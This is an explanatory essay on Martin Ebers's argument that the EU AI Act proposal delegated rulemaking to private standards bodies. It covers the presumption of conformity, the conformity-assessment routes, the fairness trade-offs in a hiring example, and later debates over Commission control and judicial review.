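# Martin Ebers on standards and delegated rulemaking in the EU AI Act proposal

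## How the 2021 proposal relied on technical standards

Martin Ebers is a legal scholar who specialises in information technology law and liability. His *Standardizing AI* (2022) is about the Artificial Intelligence Act that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 21 April 2021. When he wrote it, he was Associate Professor of IT Law at the University of Tartu in Estonia and a research fellow at the Humboldt University of Berlin. It is chapter 22 of *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, pages 321 to 344. Cambridge University Press put the chapter online on 28 July 2022, and an earlier version had circulated as a paper since 2021.

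Ebers, in *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence*, a blog article that summarises the paper, argued that the proposal put only broadly worded duties for high-risk AI into law and left private standards bodies to settle what those duties meant. Many of the choices involved were ethical and legal, in his view, and parliaments, interest groups and courts had too little control over the bodies that would make them. He called this delegated rulemaking: private bodies exercise a power to make rules that have legal effect. (The "delegated acts" of the EU treaties are something else, namely measures that the Commission itself adopts.)

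The method Ebers wrote about comes from EU product law and is much older than the AI Act. It is behind the CE mark on toys and electrical goods.

### The New Legislative Framework

By the mid-1980s, the governments of the European Community, the EU's forerunner, wanted to stop the spread of highly technical directives that each dealt with a single product. The *Council Resolution on a new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (1985) set out a different method. Legislation would contain only the "essential requirements" that a product had to meet, and standards organisations would write the technical specifications. Those specifications would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to a harmonised standard met the essential requirements. A producer who chose another design would have to prove that the product met them.

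The ministers made it a condition that the Commission give the standards bodies formal mandates, so that the standards would be good enough to stand in for the legal requirements, and that public authorities remain responsible for safety. A government could still pull a dangerous product from the market or contest the standard it followed. The Council of the European Communities also wanted the essential requirements "worded precisely enough" to be enforceable law, so that a certifier could judge a product against them even where no standard existed.

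Four years later, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution on a global approach to conformity assessment* (1989) added a common policy on how to check that products comply. Legislation in 2008 and 2019 reworked these rules into what is now the New Legislative Framework.

The EU recognises three private bodies as European standardisation organisations: CEN, which covers most industries, CENELEC, which covers electrical technology, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) governs their work for the EU. It defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that one of these bodies adopts at the Commission's request for applying EU harmonisation legislation.

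The process begins with a standardisation request, the Commission's formal decision asking for standards to support a particular law. Committees of experts then write the standards. The committee for AI is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Four EU-funded organisations represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standard-setting. The Commission and the standards bodies together check the draft against the request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it "without delay" in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Publishing this reference gives the standard its legal effect.

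That effect is the presumption of conformity, under which a product that follows a cited standard counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, public authorities bear the burden of disproving conformity. Standards rarely cover an entire law, so each cited AI standard is to include an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.

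Complying with a harmonised standard is one of several ways to meet the law. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, write that it is the most important in practice, because a manufacturer that uses its own specifications has the harder task of showing that they are good enough.

### From the framework to the AI proposal

The article numbers and wording below come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). The Act the EU adopted in 2024 differs in places. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and put light transparency duties on others, such as chatbots. Most of its provisions concerned high-risk AI systems, which could go on the market only if they met a list of requirements.

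Article 6 sorted high-risk AI systems into two groups. The first was AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a machine, lift or medical device for which EU law already required an outside check. The second covered "stand-alone" systems in eight areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment, credit scoring, policing and border control. For this second group, the Commission was concerned mainly with fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

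The essential requirements were in Title III, Chapter 2 (Articles 8 to 15) and covered risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Following the New Legislative Framework, most of them set a goal without specifying a measure. A system had to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret its output (Article 13) and reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" (Article 15), and any risk remaining after all precautions had to be "judged acceptable" (Article 9). In its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, the European Commission described these as common mandatory requirements that harmonised standards would make operational. Providers, meaning the firms or public bodies that put a system on the market under their own name, could also use other specifications or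 their own engineering judgement. The Commission valued this flexibility because it expected the technology to keep changing.

Article 40 granted a presumption of conformity with the requirements to any high-risk system that followed a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, "to the extent those standards cover those requirements".

The proposal also relied on standards in other provisions. Article 9(3) required a provider's risk management to take account of the state of the art, including as reflected in harmonised standards. Article 12(1) was stricter, providing that a system's logging functions "shall conform to recognised standards or common specifications". Harmonised standards are generally voluntary, but on this one point the proposal made some kind of outside specification compulsory.

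Article 41 allowed the Commission to adopt common specifications where harmonised standards did not exist, where it found them insufficient, or where a specific safety or fundamental-rights concern needed attention. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission issues itself, after a vote by a committee of member-state representatives. They carried the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards but were more binding. A provider that departed from them had to justify that its own solution was "at least equivalent", which the proposal did not require of a provider that chose not to follow a harmonised standard.

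Article 43 set out who carries out the conformity assessment, the process of verifying that a system meets the requirements. Either the provider does it alone ("internal control", or self-assessment), or a notified body takes part. A notified body is an independent organisation, usually private, that a national authority has designated to examine products.

| Type of system | Provider applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider applies them only in part, or not at all |
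|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification (Annex III, point 1) | Provider chooses self-assessment or a notified body | Notified body |
| Other stand-alone systems (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| AI in machinery, toys, medical devices and similar products (Annex II, section A) | The procedure in the product's own law, with an opt-out from outside checks where that law offers one | The same procedure, without the opt-out |

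Seven of the eight areas in Annex III fell under self-assessment whether or not the provider used a standard. Banks' credit-scoring systems were a partial exception, since their assessment formed part of banking supervision. The European Commission reasoned that professional certifiers had long experience with product safety but little with AI, and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. In the public consultation before the proposal, more than half of those who expressed a view on enforcement, especially business associations, had favoured combining self-assessment beforehand with official enforcement afterwards. Article 43(6) allowed the Commission to bring notified bodies into the seven areas later.

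The explanatory memorandum presented biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits, as the exception that would face third-party assessment. Article 43(1), however, let providers choose to assess their own systems if they had applied harmonised standards or, where they existed, common specifications. Providers that had not applied either, or could not because neither was available, had to go to a notified body. Applying a cited standard could therefore remove the need for third-party assessment as well as ease the burden of proof.

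### A CV-screening system, from legal text to CE mark

A hypothetical firm sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It trained the software on past applications and recruiters' decisions about them. Annex III, point 4(a), covers AI for recruitment, including "screening or filtering applications", so the software is a high-risk AI system. In the proposal's terms, the firm is the "provider" and the employer who buys the software is the "user".

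Under Article 10(3), the firm's training, validation and testing data had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". (The final Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible".) The data also had to have statistical properties appropriate to the people on whom the employer would use the system. Under Article 10(2), the firm had to examine the data for possible biases and work out how to deal with gaps.

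Article 10 gave no number or method for deciding whether data were representative or free of errors. For a hiring system, the firm would have to decide whether the data should represent past applicants, those likely to apply next year, or the whole local workforce. If recruiters once turned down good candidates because of their age, the record of those decisions may be accurate but still a poor guide to who was suitable. The firm would have to decide whether that counted as an "error". Under a separate presumption in Article 42(1), a system trained and tested on data from the specific geographical, behavioural and functional setting of its intended use was presumed to comply, but only with the duty in Article 10(4) to take that setting into account.

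A harmonised standard would fill this gap. The European Commission later asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including the governance and quality of datasets. A standard on datasets might list the groups of applicants that a provider must compare, give a sampling procedure for finding mislabelled records, and set a limit on missing entries. If CEN and CENELEC publish such a standard, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the firm follows the procedure and keeps the results, its data would be presumed to meet Article 10(3), so far as the standard covers that paragraph. The presumption would not cover human oversight or cybersecurity, for which the firm would need other standards or its own solutions.

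The firm next prepares the technical documentation that Annex IV prescribes. In it, the firm describes where its data came from, how it labelled and cleaned them, and which metrics it used to test for discriminatory effects. It also lists the harmonised standards it has applied. The firm then assesses itself using three checks that the European Commission set out in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the essential requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

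If the firm is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity (Article 48), which is issued under its sole responsibility and names the standards it relied on. It must keep the declaration available to national authorities for ten years. It also adds the CE mark (Article 49), which for software may have to go on the packaging or accompanying documents, and registers the system in a public EU database (Article 51). The software can then go on sale in every member state without any outside body having examined it. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, the European Commission estimated compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000, with perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

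Afterwards, a national authority can ask for the documentation and, if it gives reasons, the system's logs (Article 23). If it doubts the training data, it has to rebut the presumption of conformity that the standard created. If the firm substantially modifies the software, it must repeat the assessment (Article 43(4)).

If the firm instead chooses not to follow the dataset standard, it can still assess itself, because recruitment falls under point 4 of Annex III. But its technical documentation must describe in detail the solutions it adopted in place of the standard, and its quality management system must set out how those solutions ensure compliance (Article 17(1)(e)). When an authority asks, the firm must show that its data are representative and free of errors without the benefit of a presumption of conformity.

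The 1985 resolution was stricter with manufacturers that used their own criteria instead of the standard, requiring them to obtain an attestation from an independent body. The AI proposal kept this rule for biometric identification. A firm selling face recognition that did not follow the standard would have needed an assessment by a notified body, with full access to the training and testing data and, where the assessment required it, to the source code.

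## Ebers's argument that standards are rulemaking without adequate control

Under the proposal, the firm selling CV-screening software would have looked to a standard to learn what counts as "representative" data. Ebers doubted that a standards body could answer such questions well. His larger objection, which takes up most of the summary of his paper, was that private bodies should not answer them.

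### Practical doubts about standards for AI

In October 2021, Ebers and four other members of the Robotics & AI Law Society published a wider critique of the proposal, *The European Commission’s Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Ebers, Hoch and colleagues, 2021). They credited standards with spreading technology quickly and helping systems work together, and thought that uniform criteria could support legal requirements and ethical values. But Ebers questioned how far anyone could turn legal and ethical demands on AI into technical specifications.

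In the impact assessment accompanying its proposal, the Commission assumed that a large set of harmonised standards could be available within three to four years, by 2024 or 2025. Ebers questioned whether this was realistic, citing Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI, according to which work on standards for ethical AI was still at an early stage. His doubt was justified, since Niestadt (2026), in the European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*, still listed the publication of harmonised standards among the causes of delay in applying the Act.

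Several of his reasons concern the technology. Research moves so fast that a standard may soon be obsolete. Industries that use AI have different requirements, so a criterion that suits credit scoring may be useless for a medical device. A system that keeps learning needs constant assessment. The quality of many systems also depends on the data people feed into them, so it is hard to write criteria that an assessor could verify everywhere. Ebers added that AI systems are "sociotechnical", meaning their effects depend on the people and organisations around them as well as on the software. The same CV-ranking program may do little harm where recruiters read every application and a lot where they read only the top ten, and a standard that covered only the software would not account for this difference.

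Standards bodies can meet some of these difficulties by revising their standards often and writing separate standards for each sector. The open questions about bias and transparency are harder because more engineering does not settle them. Ebers and colleagues observed that "bias" has no generally accepted definition and that EU anti-discrimination law has gaps and ambiguities when applied to algorithms. They also noted that some notions of fairness are incompatible. Group fairness compares results across groups, while individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people.

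Selecting equal shares of men and women can conflict with giving qualified applicants equal chances. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A program that shortlists 20 qualified men and 20 qualified women selects the same share of each group, but it selects every qualified woman and only half of the qualified men. A program that gives each qualified applicant a 50% chance would shortlist about 20 men and 10 women, so men would be selected at twice the rate of women. A standard for hiring software would have to require one of these results or leave the choice to the provider. Statisticians can describe the trade-off, but they cannot determine from their expertise which applicants should lose out.

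Ebers and colleagues saw a similar problem with transparency. Earlier EU policy papers had focused on whether people could explain an AI system's results, but the proposal required only that users be able to "interpret" them. Ebers and colleagues complained that it did not clarify how explaining and interpreting were related.

Ebers also asked whether the standards bodies had enough expertise to translate legal requirements and ethical values into standards. They could perhaps recruit lawyers and ethicists, which would improve the drafting, but an ethicist has no more authority than an engineer to decide for everyone else which kind of fairness the law should favour. The objection about power would therefore remain even if the practical doubts were fully resolved.

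### From voluntary standards to rulemaking power

Although harmonised standards are formally voluntary, Ebers thought there could be "no doubt" that the standards bodies exercise rulemaking power. His summary gives the reasoning in a few sentences. With the unstated step filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, member states must accept every high-risk AI system that conforms to it.
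2. A member state that imposes additional national requirements on those systems risks infringement proceedings, in which the Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice.
3. The standards bodies alone are responsible for what the standard says.
4. Whoever alone settles the content of a text that binds states in this way is making rules, whatever the text is called.

Ebers did not state the fourth step, but much of his argument depends on it. He worded his conclusion with some care, writing that cited standards have binding effects "close to those of legal norms".

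Ebers described the member states as the parties bound by the standards. A national authority cannot disregard the presumption of conformity, even though a provider may choose another method. The objection that standards hardly look like law because providers can ignore them without penalty therefore does not meet the argument as Ebers put it.

Providers were also less free to depart from standards in practice than they were formally. *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU’s Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the digital-rights network EDRi, predicted that the presumption of conformity would leave providers "heavily incentivised" to follow standards. The incentive was weaker for the CV-screening firm, which would assess itself whether or not it followed them, than for a seller of face recognition.

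More importantly, the freedom not to follow a standard protects providers from having to use a method that does not suit them, but does nothing for the people whom the software ranks. A job applicant's protection depends on the least demanding route by which the product can lawfully reach the market. If a dataset standard tolerated large gaps in the data on older workers, a provider could follow it, and an authority would have to begin by presuming that the data were good enough. Standards bodies therefore decide what is sufficient for compliance, even if they do not decide what is necessary. When a law exists to protect third parties, deciding what is sufficient is a large part of the power to make that law.

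The summary makes the claims about member states sound more certain than they are. "Must accept" is too strong, since an authority can rebut the presumption, and the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. The threat of infringement proceedings depends on whether the Act leaves room for stricter national rules. Ebers and colleagues criticised the proposal for not making this clear. It could have been full harmonisation, which forbids member states to go further, or minimum harmonisation, under which some additional national requirements would have been lawful.

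A weaker version of the argument still holds after these corrections. The standards bodies would have set a default with legal force, which public authorities could set aside only case by case and with evidence. This power is less than legislation but much more than technical advice, which is enough to raise the question of control.

It is also not unique to AI. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), another early legal analysis, pointed out that even "technical" safety standards involve value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable when the evidence is uncertain. The AI proposal was new in bringing broad questions of fundamental rights into the same system.

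### Parliament, interest groups and the courts

Ebers argued that public control was weak from the start of the process. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a harmonised standard, but neither has a binding veto. He thought the Commission also had little influence over the content of standards, although it requests and cites them.

As evidence, Ebers cited the Commission's 2016 Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules. In it, the Commission places the technical content of standards "under the entire responsibility of the European standardisation organisations" and acknowledges that EU legislation provides no procedure for public authorities to verify or approve that content systematically. Ebers argued that the check of each draft against the Commission's request largely concerned form, which the Commission's defenders dispute.

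Interest groups might have made up for some of this, but Ebers thought their position was weak too. Under the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC, they could see documents, offer advice, comment on drafts and submit technical contributions, but they could not vote. They could lose even this role when CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard from an international body such as ISO or IEC, because the drafting was already over and the European groups may have had no seat in the body that did it. The European Commission confirms that agreements between the European and international bodies allow the adoption of international standards "in full".

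There were also practical obstacles. According to Ebers, most civil society organisations and consumer associations had no experience of standardisation, and some had no representation at EU level. Committees met all over Europe and generally charged for participation, and a single standard could take years. A trade union with one policy officer for technology would struggle to follow JTC 21, let alone change a draft. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an assessment of the proposal based on ordoliberal economics, cites Ebers's chapter on the danger of regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. It adds that the market power of large technology companies increases this danger.

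Unequal resources alone do not show that standard-setting is worse than legislation, because money and expertise also count in parliamentary lobbying. Ebers compared the two and concluded that interest groups could not realistically influence AI standards as they could influence public legislation. The best support for this conclusion is that the public does not elect standards committees. Consumers and workers help to elect the members of the European Parliament, who therefore have to consider them even when their lobbyists are outspent.

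Ebers described harmonised standards as "in essence immune from judicial review". A standard could come before the EU's Court of Justice through an action for annulment, which asks the Court to strike down an EU act, or through a national court's request for a preliminary ruling. In *James Elliott*, the Court had accepted that it could interpret harmonised standards in preliminary rulings, but Ebers thought it unlikely to rule on whether they were valid.

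Even if a court did agree to review a standard, Ebers expected little scrutiny of its substance. The standard would remain the work of a private organisation, so the only EU act open to challenge would be the Commission's decision to publish a reference to it. The court would ask whether the Commission had made an error in that decision, and if the Commission had looked mainly at formalities, the court would too. This part of the argument therefore depends on his account of the Commission's check, because if the Commission had to examine content closely, a court could ask whether it had done so properly.

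A person harmed by a bad standard would have had trouble getting that far. Ebers and colleagues pointed out that the proposal gave affected individuals no right to complain to the supervising authorities or to sue a provider for breaching the proposal's requirements. A rejected job applicant would have had to sue under another law, such as anti-discrimination law, and then persuade a national judge that the validity of the dataset standard mattered to the case.

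*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that more judicial review of standards could undermine the legal basis of the New Legislative Framework, which assumes that standards bodies are private and outside judicial scrutiny. If the Court treats these bodies as rulemakers and reviews their work, it may have to conclude that the Commission has unlawfully delegated its own rulemaking power to private bodies.

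### What Ebers proposed instead

Ebers concluded that the task was too much for the standards bodies, and that ethical and legal decisions about AI required "a political debate involving society as a whole". He mainly proposed settling the fundamental choices through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the member states' governments decide together. In his view, the Act should "establish legally binding obligations regarding the essential requirements", which standards should then specify for particular applications.

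Taken literally, this adds nothing, because the proposal's essential requirements were already binding law. The idea is clearer in the longer critique, where Ebers and colleagues listed questions that the Act itself should answer: which forms of algorithmic discrimination to prohibit, how providers should mitigate bias, what type and degree of transparency a system needs, and how to explain AI-driven decisions comprehensibly. The remedy was therefore more definite law, similar to the precision that ministers had asked of essential requirements in 1985.

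For hiring software, the legislature might require providers to compare selection rates between men and women, and say how large a difference they must justify. A standard could then specify the sample size, the statistical test and the records to keep. The legislature would have chosen between group and individual fairness, leaving the standards committee to work out how to measure the result.

The division is harder to maintain for some of the listed questions than for others. A parliament can decide who is entitled to an explanation, but how to mitigate bias depends heavily on the system and its data. On bias, Ebers's practical doubts also weaken the case for his own remedy. If the technology changes too fast and varies too much between sectors for a committee to write good rules, a statute that takes years to amend is unlikely to do better. His case for legislation has to rest on who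 is entitled to make the choice, because standards bodies are faster and know more about the technology.

The longer critique sometimes asked for looser wording. The proposal required training data to be "free of errors", which Ebers and colleagues called practically impossible. They noted that some privacy techniques deliberately add noise to data, which would count as error on a strict reading. They proposed instead a duty to take "appropriate measures" to ensure that data are free of errors. This is more sensible but vaguer, and under the proposal's design a standards body would again have had to decide which measures are appropriate.

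Ebers wanted a fairer process for the standards that remained. Societal stakeholders could receive voting rights, rights of appeal, access to technical bodies and advisory groups, and free access to standards and related documents for non-commercial purposes. He expected these changes to offset the effects of private rulemaking "at least in part". Votes and access would directly address the weak position of interest groups, though a vote is of little use to an organisation that cannot afford to attend meetings. None of the proposals would give Parliament a veto over a standard or make it easier to challenge one in court. Judicial control would improve only indirectly, because the choices moved into legislation would be open to the same review as any EU law.

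Ebers and colleagues also thought the proposal gave providers too much discretion over how to meet its broad requirements. They urged the Commission to explore independent checks before sale for at least some high-risk systems, rather than rely on self-assessment alone. As a warning about the CE mark, they cited 400,000 defective breast implants that the German company TÜV Rheinland had certified as safe. This example fits awkwardly with their recommendation because TÜV Rheinland was itself an outside certifier. It suggests that the value of an independent check depends on the certifier and the criteria it applies.

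### Ebers on standards since 2022

Micklitz (2023) thanked Ebers for comments on a draft of *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation*, a report for the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC. Ebers's own next substantial work on the Act, *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers 2024), came after the EU had adopted it and made a different criticism. He argued that important parts of the Act did not match obligations to actual risks, and so regulated too much in some areas and too little in others.

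In his later paper, Ebers presented harmonised standards mainly as part of the solution. The fuller working-paper version (Ebers, 2024) cited the 2022 chapter and repeated its description of the essential requirements. But he also wrote that providers "will enjoy legal certainty" once the Commission has cited the standards, and he counted standards among the "powerful tools" for clarifying the Act and keeping it up to date. He did not return in that passage to the missing veto, the groups without votes or the limits of judicial review.

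Ebers also changed his view of broad wording. In 2021 he cited the phrase "sufficiently transparent" as an example of a rule that left too much open. In the 2024 article he welcomed the same phrase as flexible enough to let authorities treat simple and complex systems differently. He now thought Commission guidelines were sufficient to clarify Articles 8 to 15 for different technologies, whereas earlier he had wanted the legislature to decide.

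Part of the explanation is that by 2024 the law was in force, and Ebers was asking how to apply it well. The article also had support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, which Ebers acknowledged on the first page while stating that the views were his own and the research independent. He still considered product-safety law ill-suited to protecting human rights, and he warned that attempts to measure risk can conceal "hidden policy choices". Both points are close to his earlier claim that AI standards settle ethical questions under a technical name. The 2024 article does not withdraw that claim, but it focuses mainly on the cost and uncertainty of regulation, which a finished set of standards helps to reduce.

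## The defence of standards, and the dispute over public control and the courts

By 2024 Ebers had come to see harmonised standards as useful tools, but the people who run the system make a stronger case for them than he did. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, Sebastian Hallensleben (2025), writing as chair of JTC 21, argues that lawmakers lack specialist technical knowledge and that technology has moved on by the time they have negotiated a complex law. He says standards committees have the specialists and can often work somewhat faster. He sees the EU's method, in use since the 1980s, as a way to combine the strengths of lawmakers and standards committees. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a case note on the leading judgment about standards, says this method has contributed significantly to the EU's internal market.

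The European Commission defended the role of industry in its reply of 12 February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. It argued that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical specialists from industry, and that private firms will be the main users of those specifications. Campaigners had asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including rules on conflicts of interest. The Commission answered that such rules would shut AI providers out of JTC 21 and deprive it of expertise it needs. Standards also give firms legal certainty, since a provider that follows a cited standard knows what an authority will expect of it.

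Hallensleben conceded that standardisation "is not democratic", but said its legitimacy comes from consensus and inclusion. Committees must involve everyone a standard affects and keep working on a draft until nearly all of them agree. In principle this can protect a minority better than a parliamentary vote does, because a consumer expert who rejects a draft can hold it up. But Hallensleben also admitted that full-time experts from large companies know the procedures better and find it easier to advance their employers' agenda. People from universities and civil society often fit the work around other jobs and struggle to pay for travel, so the long search for agreement favours those with the time and money to keep attending.

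Experience with AI has weakened the claim about speed. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay, and it had not yet cited any standards for the Act. The claim about expertise is sounder, but it justifies delegation only for questions that experts can answer using their expertise.

### Whether the choices are technical

Michael Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* lists what the drafter of a standard would have to decide under several articles of the 2021 proposal. Article 9 required providers to identify a system's "known and foreseeable risks" but did not specify who had to be at risk. A drafter would have to decide whether to count risks to groups as well as individuals, and if so, which groups. The loss of a job or a loan is an obvious harm. Veale pointed out that researchers also recognise harm when a system stereotypes people or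 cannot process their dialect. He added that people may change how they work to suit a system; for example, applicants might all start writing their CVs for the screening program. If a standard left the risk of such changes off its list, a provider could follow the standard without looking for it.

Article 14 required that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly. Veale asked how low a system's confidence must be before it has to warn them, and whether 80% would be low enough. Suppose the CV-screening program scores 1,000 applications, and a recruiter must read every one scored with less than 80% confidence. The recruiter might have to read 150 applications, or 500 if the threshold were 95%. The employer pays for the extra reading, and applicants whom the program misjudged get a second chance. An engineer can measure both effects but has no special knowledge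 of how many hours of a recruiter's time a fairer chance is worth. Veale's point was that a standards body makes a value judgement if it sets the figure, but has hardly written a standard if it leaves the choice to providers.

The European Ombudsman took a similar view in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter to the Commission's president. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

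The Commission responds that drafters should not be making such choices. Its officials will judge finished AI standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The Commission says a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible so that anyone can verify compliance objectively.

These criteria are hard to meet together when the law itself uses a word like "appropriate". A standard that requires 90% accuracy leaves no room for arbitrary choices, but by choosing that figure, its drafters have interpreted "an appropriate level of accuracy". If they let the provider choose the figure, they avoid interpreting the phrase but leave the required level unsettled. Committees that write standards for kettles mostly avoid this problem because hardly anyone disputes that electric shocks are bad.

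The Commission's best evidence is its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for the way organisations manage AI. The Commission examined whether the standard could cover the duty in Article 17 to have a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems, and ruled the standard unsuitable. The political scientists Hennessy and Mügge explain in *European standardization in flux* (2026) that ISO had operational risk in mind, whereas the Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Members of JTC 21 had objected on the same ground.

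Both sides can cite this episode. An international committee had defined "risk" in a way that did not match the interests the Act protects, and a European committee could have adopted the definition with the rest of the text. That is close to what Ebers feared. But the Commission noticed, and it could reject the standard because the Act names the interests at stake. The Act gives much less guidance on how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many.

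Gornet and Maxwell would keep standards away from such questions altogether. They argue that nobody can use a technical standard to certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge must decide them. They think a fairness standard can define measures and a common vocabulary, but should not prescribe which measure to use for a given purpose or how much unfairness is acceptable.

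Their example from face recognition shows how much a fairness test depends on the measure. A test can compare the groups for which a system works best and worst, or it can average the error rates of all groups. Suppose a system errs for 1% of the people in four groups and 16% in a fifth. The average is 4%, the same as if it erred for 4% of people in every group, so the average doesn't show how badly the fifth group fares. Comparing the best and worst groups would show this, but that measure is less stable, and a slight change in the test can completely change the result.

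Gornet and Maxwell's proposal would keep committees out of politics, but they expect manufacturers to display whichever measure makes their product look fair. If a harmonised standard listed five measures and gave a presumption of conformity to a provider that used any of them, the provider would make the choice that the committee had avoided. Gornet and Maxwell want regulators and judges to decide whether a score is good enough in a particular case, but that can happen only if somebody brings the case. They also recognise that harmonised standards tend to set thresholds because their purpose is to signal compliance, and they doubt that such standards on fundamental rights are desirable at all. The critics have the stronger argument in this first dispute, because many of the choices are political and neither the checklist nor a purely descriptive standard returns them to the legislature.

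### How much of the content the Commission controls

Political choices in a standard would matter less if a public body controlled them. In January 2025 the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, that it "is not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce. The Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with recent case law. A year later the Commission called the quotation incomplete and claimed a "central role" before, during and after drafting.

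Policymakers told Hennessy and Mügge that the Commission negotiates much of the substance with the standards bodies before it issues its request. During drafting, CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months. Seven Commission officials, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation, are registered in JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They explain the law to the experts and point out faults that would keep a standard out of the Official Journal, but they do not draft standards.

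In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the Act. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the drafts fitted together. The Commission will assess the finished standards again before it cites them. Outside consultants ordinarily do this work, but for AI the Commission has decided to use its own staff. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

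Ebers gave a very different account in 2021. He cited the Commission's 2016 handbook, in which it acknowledged that it had no procedure for systematically verifying the content of standards, and concluded that it mainly checked their form. That conclusion is out of date for AI, because officials now check substance when they read every draft and reject an international standard over its concept of risk. The Commission says it made several improvements after *James Elliott*, including internal guidance on checking standards before citation. However, another item on its list, a handbook on standardisation, dates from 2015, the year before the judgment.

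His claim about the missing veto has held up better, since the Commission itself rules on any objection. Most of the new scrutiny also depends on the Commission's willingness to supply staff. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was involved in AI standards "much more than usual", so it may not give the same attention to the next law that relies on standards.

The Commission itself insists that its control also has a limit. It "is not empowered to interfere" in the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and matches the essential requirements. It could refuse ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard did not match them. But several quite different standards could match a duty to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, and by the Commission's account it would have to accept any of them. Its control is therefore weakest over the choices that Veale described,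 where the law contains little to check a draft against.

Refusal is also a crude form of control, because the Commission can send a draft back but cannot rewrite it, and each refusal leaves providers without a standard for longer. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to write its own common specifications, though it kept the option open in case the finished standards proved inadequate.

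Hennessy and Mügge think the Commission is stronger than this suggests. Drawing on more than fifty documents and interviews with ten people involved in AI standards, they identified eleven tactics by which the EU can influence standards bodies. The EU contributes to the budgets of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and could take away the exclusive role that its law gives them. After the Commission complained about the voting power of some multinationals, especially in ETSI, a 2022 amendment reserved decisions on the standards it requests for national standards bodies. The Commission then gave ETSI only a secondary role in its request for AI standards.

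Their evidence about what happens inside the committees is thinner. Two members of JTC 21 told them that officials had intervened when drafts departed from the Act, but the interviews were off the record, and Hennessy and Mügge recorded this kind of influence as "not observed". A Commission policymaker told them that knowledge and good arguments, rather than political pressure, win in standard-setting.

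Hennessy and Mügge mainly warn that using this power may damage the system. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC paused their usual consensus process and gave six delayed drafts to a small group to finish. Hennessy and Mügge call the step unprecedented. They do not establish that the Commission pressed for it, but they would consider such pressure a serious intrusion into the work of private bodies. National standards bodies, some of them European, expressed concern.

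The warning is persuasive because Hallensleben defends standards as the product of consensus among the people affected. If their legitimacy comes from that consensus, a standard loses some of it when the committee gives way to the Commission. The standard does not gain a parliament's authority either, because the pressure came from officials. Ebers wanted stronger public control, and the Commission has supplied some, but this does little to address the part of his complaint that concerns democracy.

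### What the courts have decided

*James Elliott* began as a dispute between an Irish building company and its supplier of rock aggregate. The Irish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (2016), among other things, whether EN 13242:2002, a harmonised standard for aggregates, limited their sulphur content. According to EU Law Radar, the Court held that it could interpret the standard because it forms part of EU law. National law alone would determine whether the standard supplied an implied term of the contract between the two companies.

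The Court based this on the legal effects of a cited standard and on the Commission's role in producing it, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards body's work. The next important ruling came after Ebers's chapter.

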